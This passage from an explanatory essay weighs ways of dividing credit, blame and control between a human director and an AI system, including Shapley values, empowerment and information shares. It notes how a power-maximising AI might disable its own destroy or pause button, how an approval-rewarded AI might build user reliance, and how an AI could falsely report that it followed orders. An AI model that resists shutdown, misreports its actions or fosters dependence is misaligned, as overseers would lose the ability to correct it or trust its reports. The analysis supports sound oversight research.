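For good outcomes, Mu and Najib suggest assuming that outsiders do their best to bring the outcome about. In the charity case, every coalition would then have a value of 1, even the empty one, so both parties would get zero for a perfect delivery. Such a score could measure how far someone fell short of the best possible result, but it can't be used to divide credit for a success.

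### Blame for what a group failed to prevent

Friedenberg and Halpern begin with a case where judging people one at a time fails. A hundred fishermen share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, the fish will die out. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. Because no fisherman thought he could change the result by himself, an earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner assigns each of them almost no blame, although the group is clearly to blame.

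Their solution has two steps. They first score each group by what it could have done together, for example by lobbying for fines or installing sensors. The score for each option is

(reduction in the probability of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N

where N sets how much costs matter. A group's blameworthiness is its highest score over the options open to it. If the fishermen had no common language, coordination would have cost too much and the score would be close to zero. The second step treats these scores as coalition values and uses the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members.

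In one worked example, a committee of seven fails to pass a good bill that needed four votes. One member who voted no believed that the members could have put pressure on one another at some cost, and that changing her vote would have cost her another 2,000 units. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blame would be 0.120 and the group's would still be 0.390. If she had instead thought the pressure less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly from 0.073 to 0.079 because her vote would have mattered more.

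The two steps can be separated, so someone who prefers another definition of group blame can still divide it this way. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that some philosophers would reject efficiency. D. E. Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility may be like the flavour of a stew, which nobody can divide among the ingredients.

Shapley blame can also punish improvement. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the gap between a team's best possible result and its actual one, and find that an agent's blame can increase when it does better. Suppose a director gives ambitious instructions to a poorly run AI system and the result is 0.2, when a well-run system would have reached the maximum of 1. She switches to simple instructions, which give 0.4 however well the system runs, and this is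 the best she can do with the system as it is. Her Shapley blame rises from 0.1 to 0.3:

- *Before the switch*, she could have gained 0.2 by changing her instructions, and with a well-run system her instructions would have lost nothing. Her blame is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.
- *After the switch*, she can gain nothing more with this system, but her instructions would hold even a well-run one to 0.4. Her blame is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.3.

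Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose an alternative that never penalises an agent for improving, but it leaves some of the blame unassigned. That trade-off may be worthwhile for people who have to work around an unreliable AI system.

The Shapley value can also divide part of an effect. In the sepsis simulation, part of the effect passed through the later responses of the clinician and the AI system, and Triantafyllou and colleagues used the Shapley value to split that part between the two. In this split, a coalition's value is the effect that passes through its members.

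### Groups that could have prevented the outcome

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, build the coalition values from strategic ability. They represent the situation as a game tree, which shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. A coalition has value 1 if it could have prevented the outcome and 0 if not. "Could have prevented" has three versions:

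- *Forward*: from the start, the coalition has a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the others do.
- *Strategic*: at some point in what actually happened, the coalition could still have guaranteed prevention, given what it knew.
- *Causal*: with the other players' strategies held fixed, a different strategy by the coalition would have prevented the outcome, whether or not its members knew this.

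In their best example, there are three accident victims, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to save one victim. Any three bystanders can save everyone, so each has a forward share of 1/4 for a death. Suppose only the first and third help. The fourth then has a strategic share of 1, because she knew she could save the last victim. The second has a strategic share of 0, because he could not be sure that his help would be enough.

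The causal shares also depend on what people would have done. If only the first bystander helps and the other three would have refused regardless, those three get 1/3 each. If the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third's share rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each. A goal-setter whose example or instruction would have led others to work can be responsible in the same way.

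In the version of the charity case with two AI systems working at once, the director could have stopped the delivery alone, while the systems could have stopped it only together. The causal shares are 2/3 for the director and 1/6 for each system, compared with degrees of responsibility of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The measures differ because the degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make a party decisive, while the Shapley value depends on every group the party could join. Baier and colleagues point out that their shares can be used to compare players within one game but mean little across games.

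### Two risk factors and one illness

The same division can be calculated from statistics about many people. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data they use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

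A court might ask how likely it is that each exposure was necessary. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and nothing else distorts the comparison, the probability that this worker would have stayed healthy without smoking is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or about 85%. For asbestos it is (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51, or about 79%. These add up to 164%, more than 100%, because many of these cancers needed both exposures and so count toward both probabilities.

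Luo and colleagues avoid this double counting by sorting workers according to whether they would have developed cancer under each combination of smoking and asbestos exposure. If only one exposure made a difference, it gets all the responsibility. If both were necessary, or if either was enough, each gets half. If the cancer would have happened anyway, neither gets any. Among workers who had both exposures and developed cancer, the average shares are 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for background causes.

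Nobody can observe which type a particular worker is, and the data do not determine how common each type is. The cancers that needed both exposures could be from 67% to 79% of the total. Under the equal-split rule this uncertainty cancels out, so the shares are exact. They equal the two-party Shapley values divided by the joint risk of 4.51%. For smoking, ½(0.95 − 0.12) + ½(4.51 − 0.67) = 2.335, and 2.335/4.51 is 51.77%. When a person and an AI system work together repeatedly, each party's Shapley share can be read as how often it alone made the difference, plus half of how often both were involved.

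The equal split is still one choice of rule. A rule that treats exposing workers to asbestos as worse than smoking assigns between 56% and 57% to asbestos and between 40% and 41% to smoking. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to legal and medical experts.

### Credit for a standby that did nothing

Suppose one AI system delivers the aid while another stands ready to step in. The director can succeed with either system, so the coalition values are the same as when both systems work at once, and the shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The standby system gets the same share as the one that delivered the aid, even though it never started, which looks like a serious mistake in a measure of contribution.

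Baier and colleagues accept a similar result for Suzy and Billy, who both threw rocks at the bottle, and hold them equally responsible. They compare the pair to two assassins who shoot someone at the same time, neither knowing about the other. Whose bullet arrives first is a matter of physics, but most people would hold both responsible. The comparison is convincing when both parties acted, but the standby is more like an assassin who would have fired only if the first had missed.

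A better reply is that the modeller chose coalition values that include the standby. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether credit should go only to people whose work was used or also to people who offered another route to the same result. For example, a programmer can build a feature on an existing library or write everything from scratch. They prove that under efficiency and additivity, credit depends only on the coalition values for the route taken, and that only the Shapley value for that route then satisfies all four conditions. If the route is "the first system delivers", the standby adds nothing to any coalition and gets 0, while the director and the first system get 1/2 each. A modeller can still count the standby's readiness as part of the route, but then has to defend that choice.

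Ignoring unused routes creates a bad incentive. In a simple version of Doron-Arad and Mossel's proof, a programmer can use someone else's library to get a feature worth 1, or write a poor version worth 0.1. If all the value of the good version comes from the library, the programmer gets no credit for choosing it and 0.1 for the poor version, so she writes the poor one. Training an AI system on such credit would likewise discourage it from using better tools. Splitting credit equally among everyone who could have contributed on any route removes this incentive, but it violates additivity and again gives credit to the standby.

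The standby has a better claim to credit over many deliveries. If the first system sometimes fails, having another ready raises the average chance of success. That contribution justifies some credit for the standby, but not automatically an equal share. The coalition values reflect which groups would succeed but not who usually does the work, so symmetry can require equal shares for two parties whose work was very different.

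### Goals that come before execution

The Shapley value gives equal weight to the order in which the director joins first and the order in which the AI system joins first. But the director chose the region before the AI system acted, so a critic can object that half of the calculation is based on an order that never occurred.

Frye and colleagues developed asymmetric Shapley values for a similar problem, explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. They drop symmetry and let the user give some orders more weight. One option counts only orders in which causes come before their effects, so that root causes get credit for what follows from them. In a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When sex, age, race and native country had to come before features such as education and marital status, sex had the largest value,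 because it helped predict many of the later features.

A goal-first order favours the AI system over the director. In the basic charity case, the director joins first and adds 0, then the AI system joins and adds 1, so the AI system gets all the credit. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. In any single order, the party that joins last receives everything that depends on both. When two variables carry the same information, the first gets the credit, as Frye and colleagues wanted, but when they are useful only in combination, the second gets it. For example, when the target is the product of two independent variables, each centred on zero, the second gets all the credit although the two play identical roles.

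A region and a delivery plan are useful only in combination, so someone must choose how to divide the credit between them. Advertisers make the same kind of choice when they credit a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked. Luo and colleagues note that this leaves out earlier advertisements that made the buyer more likely to respond.

If the director alone succeeds with probability 0.3, the AI system alone with probability 0.25, and the two together with certainty, the goal-first order gives the director 0.3 and the AI system 0.7. The execution-first order gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The ordinary Shapley value averages the two orders, giving the director 0.525 and the AI system 0.475. Weighting the two orders differently could put the director's share anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75, and critics of any particular division can cite that range against it.

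Defenders of equal weights can reply that the orders are only a way of calculating the shares and don't describe who acted first. One order measures what the director achieves alone, and the other measures what she adds to an AI system that is ready to act. Both quantities are defined whichever party acted first, and the coalition values give no reason to favor either. A critic who thinks that choosing the goal deserves more credit needs an argument from outside the game. To give the director more than 0.525 here, the critic would have to put more weight on the order in which the goal comes last.

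## Contribution as power over possible outcomes

Suppose two charities each use an AI system to send aid to the north, as their directors asked. The first charity's system can only pay suppliers in the region its director picked. The second charity's system has full access to the accounts and could have sent the money anywhere. Both systems get a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. Yet the first director controlled where the money went, while the second depended on the system to follow the instruction.

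On the power view, control lies in what a party could bring about, whether or not it does. People often value options they may never use. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Philip Pettit's account of freedom is a political version of the view, on which a person at the mercy of someone else's will is not free, even if the other person never interferes. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the other party does. By that standard, the director with the restricted system can guarantee that any aid goes to the north, but the director with the unrestricted system cannot, however many times it has obeyed.

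A further, practical argument is that people have to decide how much access to give an AI system before it has delivered anything. Past deliveries show what a system did under past conditions, but the damage it could do depends on its access.

### Empowerment

Mutual information between a party's actions and the outcome depends on the party's habits. If a director always picks the north, her choice carries no information. To measure power instead of habit, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, take the maximum over every way the party could choose its actions:

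empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the party's action or sequence of actions, S is the state it senses afterwards, p(a) is the probability of each action, and I is mutual information in bits. This maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to later states, which is the most information the actions could carry into those states. The calculation uses interventions on A rather than observed correlations, and it does not depend on what the party actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

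When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the party can reach. Actions with the same result count once. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one option if only the visible page matters.

Unreliable execution lowers empowerment. Suppose a director chooses which of four regions receives the money, and the AI system sends it to the wrong region one time in ten, with each of the three wrong regions equally likely. Her empowerment would be 2 bits if the system were reliable, but the errors leave 0.63 bits of uncertainty about where the money goes, which reduces her empowerment to 1.37 bits.

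### What the director and the AI system could each bring about

In the charity case, the director can name any of four regions, so she has 2 bits of empowerment as long as the AI system obeys. (Her option of naming no region is covered later, as a stop button.) The eight possible plans don't reduce this figure, because the region she chose can always be identified from the outcome. An AI system restricted to that region can pick any of eight plans, which gives it 3 bits. An AI system that can ignore instructions can reach all 32 outcomes, which gives it 5 bits even if it always obeys.

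| The AI system | Director's empowerment | AI system's empowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only choose a plan for the chosen region | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Could ignore the region but obeys | 2 bits | 5 bits | 7 bits |
| Ignores the region | 0 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |

The outcome has only 5 bits of entropy, so the two contributions, which total 7 bits, can't be shares of it. Each party's power is measured with the other's behaviour held fixed. The director has 2 bits of power if the AI system keeps obeying, but the AI system's 5 bits include the power to stop obeying, so the two parties could never use all of this power at once. In the top row, the total equals the outcome's entropy because neither party can affect the other's part of the outcome.

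With more than two parties, measuring each one's empowerment requires choosing what to hold fixed. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat everyone else's actions as noise that interferes with an agent's influence. They repeatedly recalculate each agent's best probability distribution over its actions until no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its distribution alone. In their simulation, two agents joined by a tendon each tried to maximise their own empowerment. One came to dominate when their strengths were unequal, but they cooperated when their strengths were similar.

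Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a figure of 27–56% for the share of randomly generated environments in which this happens. An AI system that gave the director more options could leave the charity's regional managers with fewer.

### A stop button that nobody presses

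If the director also has a button that cancels the delivery, she can bring about five results (aid to any one of the four regions, or no aid), so her empowerment rises to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But as long as she never presses it and still picks each region equally often, the information her choices carry into the outcome stays at 2 bits.

The argument for counting the extra 0.32 bits is that without the button, the director could no longer stop a bad delivery, even though the records of past deliveries would look exactly the same. The button matters most the first time something goes badly wrong, so her never having used it is weak evidence that she doesn't need it.

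The argument against counting the unused button as a contribution is that it made no difference to where the aid went or how it arrived. If unused power counted, an obedient AI system with full access would get credit for all 5 bits of every delivery, including the region that the director chose.

People can also keep an option without benefiting from it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines situational disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. In one of its examples, a user counts as disempowered even though they could still submit a public comment that reflects their own values.

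Oberman's model describes how an option can lose its value over time. An AI system only gives advice, and the person is free to ignore it. On each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η stays at 0.1 and δ is 0.05, ε climbs towards 2/3. A director in that position who wants aid to reach the north can guarantee it with probability only 1/3, because the AI system could advise against the north every time. Her empowerment would still be 2 bits, since that calculation assumes she can choose freely.

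Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what a person can guarantee, provided that the AI system's messages can recommend anything the person could have done. Rewarding the system for approval can give it a reason to build reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough for the later gains to outweigh the early losses. In one example, the system's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. A safety test on short sessions could therefore miss the problem.

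These results are evidence against treating every nominal option as power, but not against the power view itself. Oberman's measure correctly falls as reliance grows, because it includes only what the person can still guarantee.

A button can also influence events without anyone pressing it. If the AI system expects the director to cancel wasteful plans, it may avoid proposing them. To test for this, an experimenter can disconnect the button, tell the AI system, and see whether it chooses different plans. If it does, the button contributed to the earlier outcomes. Otherwise, the button gave the director power but contributed nothing. Unused power therefore matters when assessing who controls an arrangement, but it helps explain a particular delivery only if it changed somebody's behaviour.

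Even in an assessment of control, bits can be a poor measure of a button's importance. Empowerment gives no extra weight to the option of stopping, so the stop button adds 0.32 bits when there are four regions to choose from but would add only about 0.0014 bits with 1,000, although it would prevent the same disasters.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection to goals. Their alternative starts with capability, which is roughly the probability that a person would attain a goal if they pursued it. For a person in state s with goal g:

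- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- Otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.
- If everything ends without the goal being reached, C(s, g) = 0.

A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The number γ is slightly below 1, so that a long delay lowers the score. The expectation depends on how the person would really behave in pursuit of g, including their mistakes, and on how everyone else would behave. Adding over all the candidate goals gives the person's power in bits:

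I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. If a person can attain any of k goals with certainty, their power is log₂ k. The director can send money to any of four regions. If those regions are the goals and delay doesn't matter, her power is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. If one delivery in ten goes to the wrong region, her capability for each goal falls to 0.9. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, her power is then log₂(4 × 0.9²) ≈ 1.70 bits.

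Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, explain the exponent ζ by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes in total, and the person can get any one of them with probability 1/2. With ζ = 1, both choices give 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the choice between certain outcomes still gives 1 bit, but the choice between coin tosses gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

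The 2026 paper derives the formula from several conditions. Adding an unattainable goal must not change a person's power, and their total power across two independent situations must be the sum of their power in each. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. This last condition is the most disputable, since someone who values variety might prefer a small chance at many goals to a good chance at a few. Someone also has to choose which goals to count.

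The two measures differ most when people make mistakes. Suppose an AI system offers a menu of plans, and the person is 20 times as likely to pick the plan they want as any other given plan. With 19 plans, they pick the right one about 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power by Heitzig and Potham's measure. With 1,000 plans, they pick the right one only about 2% of the time and have about −1.4 bits, or effectively less than one attainable goal. Empowerment for the same 1,000 plans is almost 10 bits. An AI system that maximised empowerment would keep adding plans, whereas one that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at 19.

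For the same reason, an AI system that maximised capability would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and waiting a step carries a 1% penalty, so the best policy is to ask once before obeying. They also show that such a system would commit in advance to responding to commands in a particular way, because people can attain more goals when they know what their instructions will do.

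Their analysis of stop buttons is less reassuring. They consider an AI system that helps a person attain goals and can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the system and one that destroys it. For most settings of their model, a system that maximised the person's power would enable the pause button but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. It would also disable the pause button if it expected the person to pause it too often, or if the person would lose too much power without its help. So a person's measured power can rise when an AI system takes away an option. A defender of the stop button would object that the person should decide whether to keep it.

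### Goals, influence and what an observer could learn

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that empowerment and capability-based power are connected by a third quantity, goal revelation. It measures how much an observer of what happened could learn about which goal the person was pursuing:

goal revelation = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the goal, which the observer does not know in advance, and ξ (xi) is the sequence of states that followed. Revelation is 2 bits if four goals are equally likely and the person's behaviour always makes the goal clear, and zero if the person would do the same thing whatever their goal.

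Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from a simple guessing rule. The observer guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal they attained. If people attain 90% of the goals they pursue, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can be attained together, it gives

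floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N

where I is the person's capability-based power, e is the highest possible error rate and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. (If e is above (N − 1)/N, guessing at random would do at least as well, and the floor is zero.) More power therefore guarantees more revelation.

Realised influence is the information that the person's actual actions carry into later states, counted step by step to exclude the states' effects on the actions. It can't be smaller than revelation, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. It can be larger if some of the behaviour has nothing to do with the goal. For example, a director who tosses a coin to decide whether aid leaves on Monday or Tuesday adds 1 bit of influence but reveals nothing more about her aims. Empowerment is at least as large as realised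 influence because it is the most influence the person could have had over all the ways they could have acted, including the way they did.

In the charity case with a reliable AI system, all four quantities are 2 bits. The unused stop button raises only empowerment, to 2.32 bits. If one delivery in ten goes to the wrong region, all four fall to 1.37 bits, where the floor is calculated with ζ = 1.

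Revelation can be low because different goals lead to the same behaviour, as when one director picks the north to help flood victims and another picks it to please a donor. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, however skilfully the person acts. Revelation can also be low because different behaviour produces results that look the same.

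Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write of the four quantities, "None of the above is 'the amount of control the human exerted'". High revelation shows that results differ between goals, but people may still fail to attain those goals. Realised influence looks most like exerted control, but it depends on how much the person's actions vary. A director with one fixed goal and a settled way of pursuing it therefore has no realised influence, even if everything goes exactly as she wanted.

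### Influence without attainment

Empowerment can be large when a person can attain none of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which a person has three steps in which to enter one of four rooms, and each room is a possible goal. A robot can set up the environment in two ways:

- *The toggle board*: the person can flip any of seven switches, but the doors to the rooms are blocked.
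- *Assistance*: the switches are frozen, but the person can enter any room.

With the toggle board, the person can use one of seven switches or do nothing at each step, which gives eight distinguishable options. Over three steps, that is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. With assistance, they can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the toggle board and leave the person unable to attain any goal, even though assistance would let them attain every goal.

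| Case | Floor | Revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director with a reliable AI system | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with an unused stop button | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.32 |
| One delivery in ten goes to the wrong region | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Toggle board | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Assistance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |

(All figures are in bits.)

Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. An AI system could similarly let the director adjust every colour and font in the delivery report while choosing the region itself.

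Revelation can also mislead by staying high when a person never attains their goal. Suppose an interface has two goals, and a person who pursues either one attains it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the interface fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If the connections are swapped, so that pursuing each goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the person's goal just as often, and revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person now never attains their goal, and the floor drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

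The scrambled interface is harmful only while the person keeps using it in the old way. Someone who discovered the swap could regain their capability by asking for the opposite of what they wanted. Empowerment already includes this possibility because it covers every way the person could act, while capability depends on what they would actually do. Capability is the better measure of control for a user who can't discover the swap, because they can't use the extra option that empowerment includes.

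### How often the measures agree

To see whether these problems arise outside specially built examples, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take eight actions, which led to five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal. The theorem's ordering held in all 50,000 states, as it must. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits.

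They then compared which of the 50 states in each environment scored highest on each measure. The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the highest revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the result as close to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. In these environments, choosing a state by one measure usually gave a good result on the next, though often not the best.

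Agreement between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew. Their rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.86 with three goals and four actions but 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. Real tasks have far more goals and actions. The simulation also left out the two problems from the constructed examples, since every outcome was a goal and no connections were swapped. Its agreement rates are therefore probably too high for an AI system that controls which options people get.

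Companies could estimate a version of the floor from records of real use. They would need to know how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the candidate goals an average session satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. If there are four candidate goals, users attain the one they are pursuing 90% of the time, and each session satisfies exactly one goal, then revelation is at least 1.37 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this estimate to monitor whether people are gradually losing power. The estimate requires reliable records of what each user wanted, and they warn against training an AI system to raise it, because that would corrupt the measurement.

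### The control a party has and the control it believes it has

The original definition of empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive, because the channel ends at the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, this control adds nothing to your empowerment.

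This matters a great deal for a director who learns about the world through reports. Suppose she chooses the region but receives only the message "aid delivered". Her empowerment is zero if the calculation ends at the message and 2 bits if it ends at the aid. If the AI system instead sends the money regardless of her choice but always reports the region she asked for, she has 2 bits of empowerment over the reports and none over the aid. A measure of contribution should therefore end at the outcome, as in the charity calculations above.

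Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. If someone disconnects the stop button without telling the director, her objective empowerment is 2 bits and her subjective empowerment is 2.32 bits. If the button works but nobody has told her about it, the two values are swapped. Her capability is then lower than if she knew about the button, at least for the goal of stopping a delivery, because she would never press a button she doesn't know about.

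Wilson and colleagues also separate potential from actual empowerment. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball almost anywhere, but has only one sensible option if they want to score. Similarly, a director determined to help the north has 2 bits of potential empowerment but no actual empowerment. Actual empowerment seems a poor measure of her control, since the choice is still hers even if she has a strong reason for it.

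Information can increase an agent's actual control, as well as how much control it believes it has. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives an electric shock, and the cue shows which side has the cheese. Before visiting the cue, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, because left and right offer the same odds and so count as one option, with the cue as the other. Afterwards it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because all three actions have different, predictable results. If it goes straight to one side, it is trapped there and has 0 bits.

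A director who learns which region has the greatest need gains control in the same way, because she can then send aid there instead of guessing. False confidence reduces her control. If she wrongly believes that the stop button works, she has less reason to ask for another safeguard, so anyone checking whether she is in control should test the button as well as ask her about it.

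## Contribution as information settled at each decision level

The information view defines a party's contribution as the uncertainty about the outcome that its own decisions remove. Many outcomes are possible before anyone decides, and each decision rules some of them out. Power that a party is unlikely to use therefore counts for little. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, give the example of a bank's money van. The driver could steal the cargo and so has power over the bank's revenue, but they argue that someone explaining the revenue would count this only if theft were likely enough to matter. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, similarly distinguish mutual information, which measures factual influence, from channel capacity (the quantity behind empowerment),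 which measures potential influence.

Suppose three authors write a document in turn, each adding a section before passing it on. The last author had the most power over the text, because they could have rewritten all of it. It is also natural to say that each author contributed the section they wrote. Janzing and colleagues (2020) accept both descriptions and set out to measure contribution in the second sense.

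Bits are useful here because they add when the numbers of possibilities multiply. Shannon, following the engineer Ralph Hartley, called the logarithm the most natural measure of the information in a choice. Four regions with eight plans each give 32 possible outcomes, so choosing one settles 2 bits for the region plus 3 for the plan, or 5 in all. The total also doesn't depend on the number of steps. If the director first chooses between the coast and the interior, and then between two regions there, she settles 1 bit each time, the same 2 bits as if she had chosen among all four regions at once. Counting decisions, as the study of Claude Code sessions did, would have doubled her contribution.

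The resulting shares sum to one, unlike degrees of responsibility. They also reflect how much each party had to decide, whereas the Shapley shares in the charity case stayed at one half no matter how many plans the AI system compared.

### The chain rule for a goal and a plan

Let G be the goal, A the plan and Z the outcome. In the charity case, G is the region, A is the delivery plan and Z is the pair of the two. By the definition of mutual information:

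- I(G; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | G)
- I(A; Z | G) = H(Z | G) − H(Z | G, A)

Adding these lines cancels H(Z | G), and rearranging gives

H(Z) = I(G; Z) + I(A; Z | G) + H(Z | G, A)

This identity is standard information theory. Its application to the director and the AI system, like the other charity calculations below, is an original derivation and not a published result. The terms mean:

- *I(G; Z)*, the goal's term, is how much uncertainty about the outcome disappears when someone learns the goal.
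- *I(A; Z | G)*, the plan's term, is how much more disappears when someone who already knows the goal learns the plan.
- *H(Z | G, A)* is what neither choice settles, such as the effects of weather or luck.

In the charity case, the region settles 2 of the outcome's 5 bits and the plan settles the other 3. The director's information share is therefore 40%, and the AI system's is 60%.

If one delivery in ten goes to a wrong region through bad luck, the goal's term falls to 1.37 bits, just as the director's empowerment did. Luck accounts for the other 0.63 bits, so the shares are about 27% for the director, 60% for the AI system and 13% for luck. The director's share also depends on how often she picks each region. If she picks the north half the time and each other region a sixth of the time, her choice has 1.79 bits of entropy and her share in the original case drops from 40% to 37%.

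When Z is the whole sequence of states that follows, the goal's term is what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. So this term too can stay high when the director's orders go to the wrong place.

### Skilled choices and random choices

Suppose the AI system studies all eight plans and always picks the best one for the region. Anyone who knows the region and how the system works can then predict the plan, so the plan's term is zero. The outcome's entropy falls to 2 bits and the director's share is 100%, even though the AI system did all the searching.

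Suppose the AI system picks a plan by rolling an eight-sided die. The plan's term is 3 bits, the maximum for eight options, and the AI system's share is 60%, both the same as in the original case. That case assumed only that all plans were equally likely, so it could not distinguish careful selection from a die roll.

The AI system's share can even fall as the system improves. If it picks the best plan 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, the plan's term is 0.75 bits and the system's share is 27%. That share falls to zero as the system stops making mistakes.

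One defence of the shares is that they explain variation in outcomes rather than their quality. Janzing and colleagues make this distinction for trains, where a large average delay is a flaw in the timetable, while large variation in delays points to problems in running the trains. Similarly, an AI system that always finds the best plan may raise the average quality of deliveries without adding variation. This defence is sound, but a director who asks how much the AI system contributed probably also wants to know about quality.

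Another defence is that the probabilities should describe what an observer knew beforehand. A donor who has no idea which plan is best has 3 bits of uncertainty about the plan, even if the AI system's choice is fully determined. With the donor's probabilities, the shares return to 40% and 60%. But an expert who had already worked out the best plan would give the AI system no credit for the same delivery. The donor's probabilities would also give as much credit for picking a plan by rolling a die as for searching for the best one.

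### Outcomes that depend on a combination

Suppose aid can leave from an eastern or a western warehouse. The director and the AI system each enter 0 or 1 with equal probability, without seeing the other's choice. Under an exclusive-or rule, the aid leaves from the east if the digits differ and from the west if they match.

The outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Learning the director's digit leaves both warehouses equally likely, so I(G; Z) = 0. Learning the AI system's digit as well determines the warehouse, so I(A; Z | G) = 1. If we count the AI system first, it gets 0 bits and the director gets 1. The two play identical roles, but the full bit goes to whichever we count second.

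The same is true of encryption in an example from Janzing and colleagues, where a computer combines a text with a random secret key. Without the key, nobody can detect any statistical connection between the text and its encrypted version, yet the text clearly contributed to it.

Order can have the opposite effect when the choices overlap. If each region has its own best plan and the AI system always picks it, the plan reveals the region. Counting the plan first then credits the AI system with both of the outcome's bits and the director with none.

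| Case | Goal counted first: director, AI system | Plan counted first: director, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| All plans equally likely, by selection or by die | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Always the best plan, different for each region | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

(All figures are in bits.)

### Averaging over the orders

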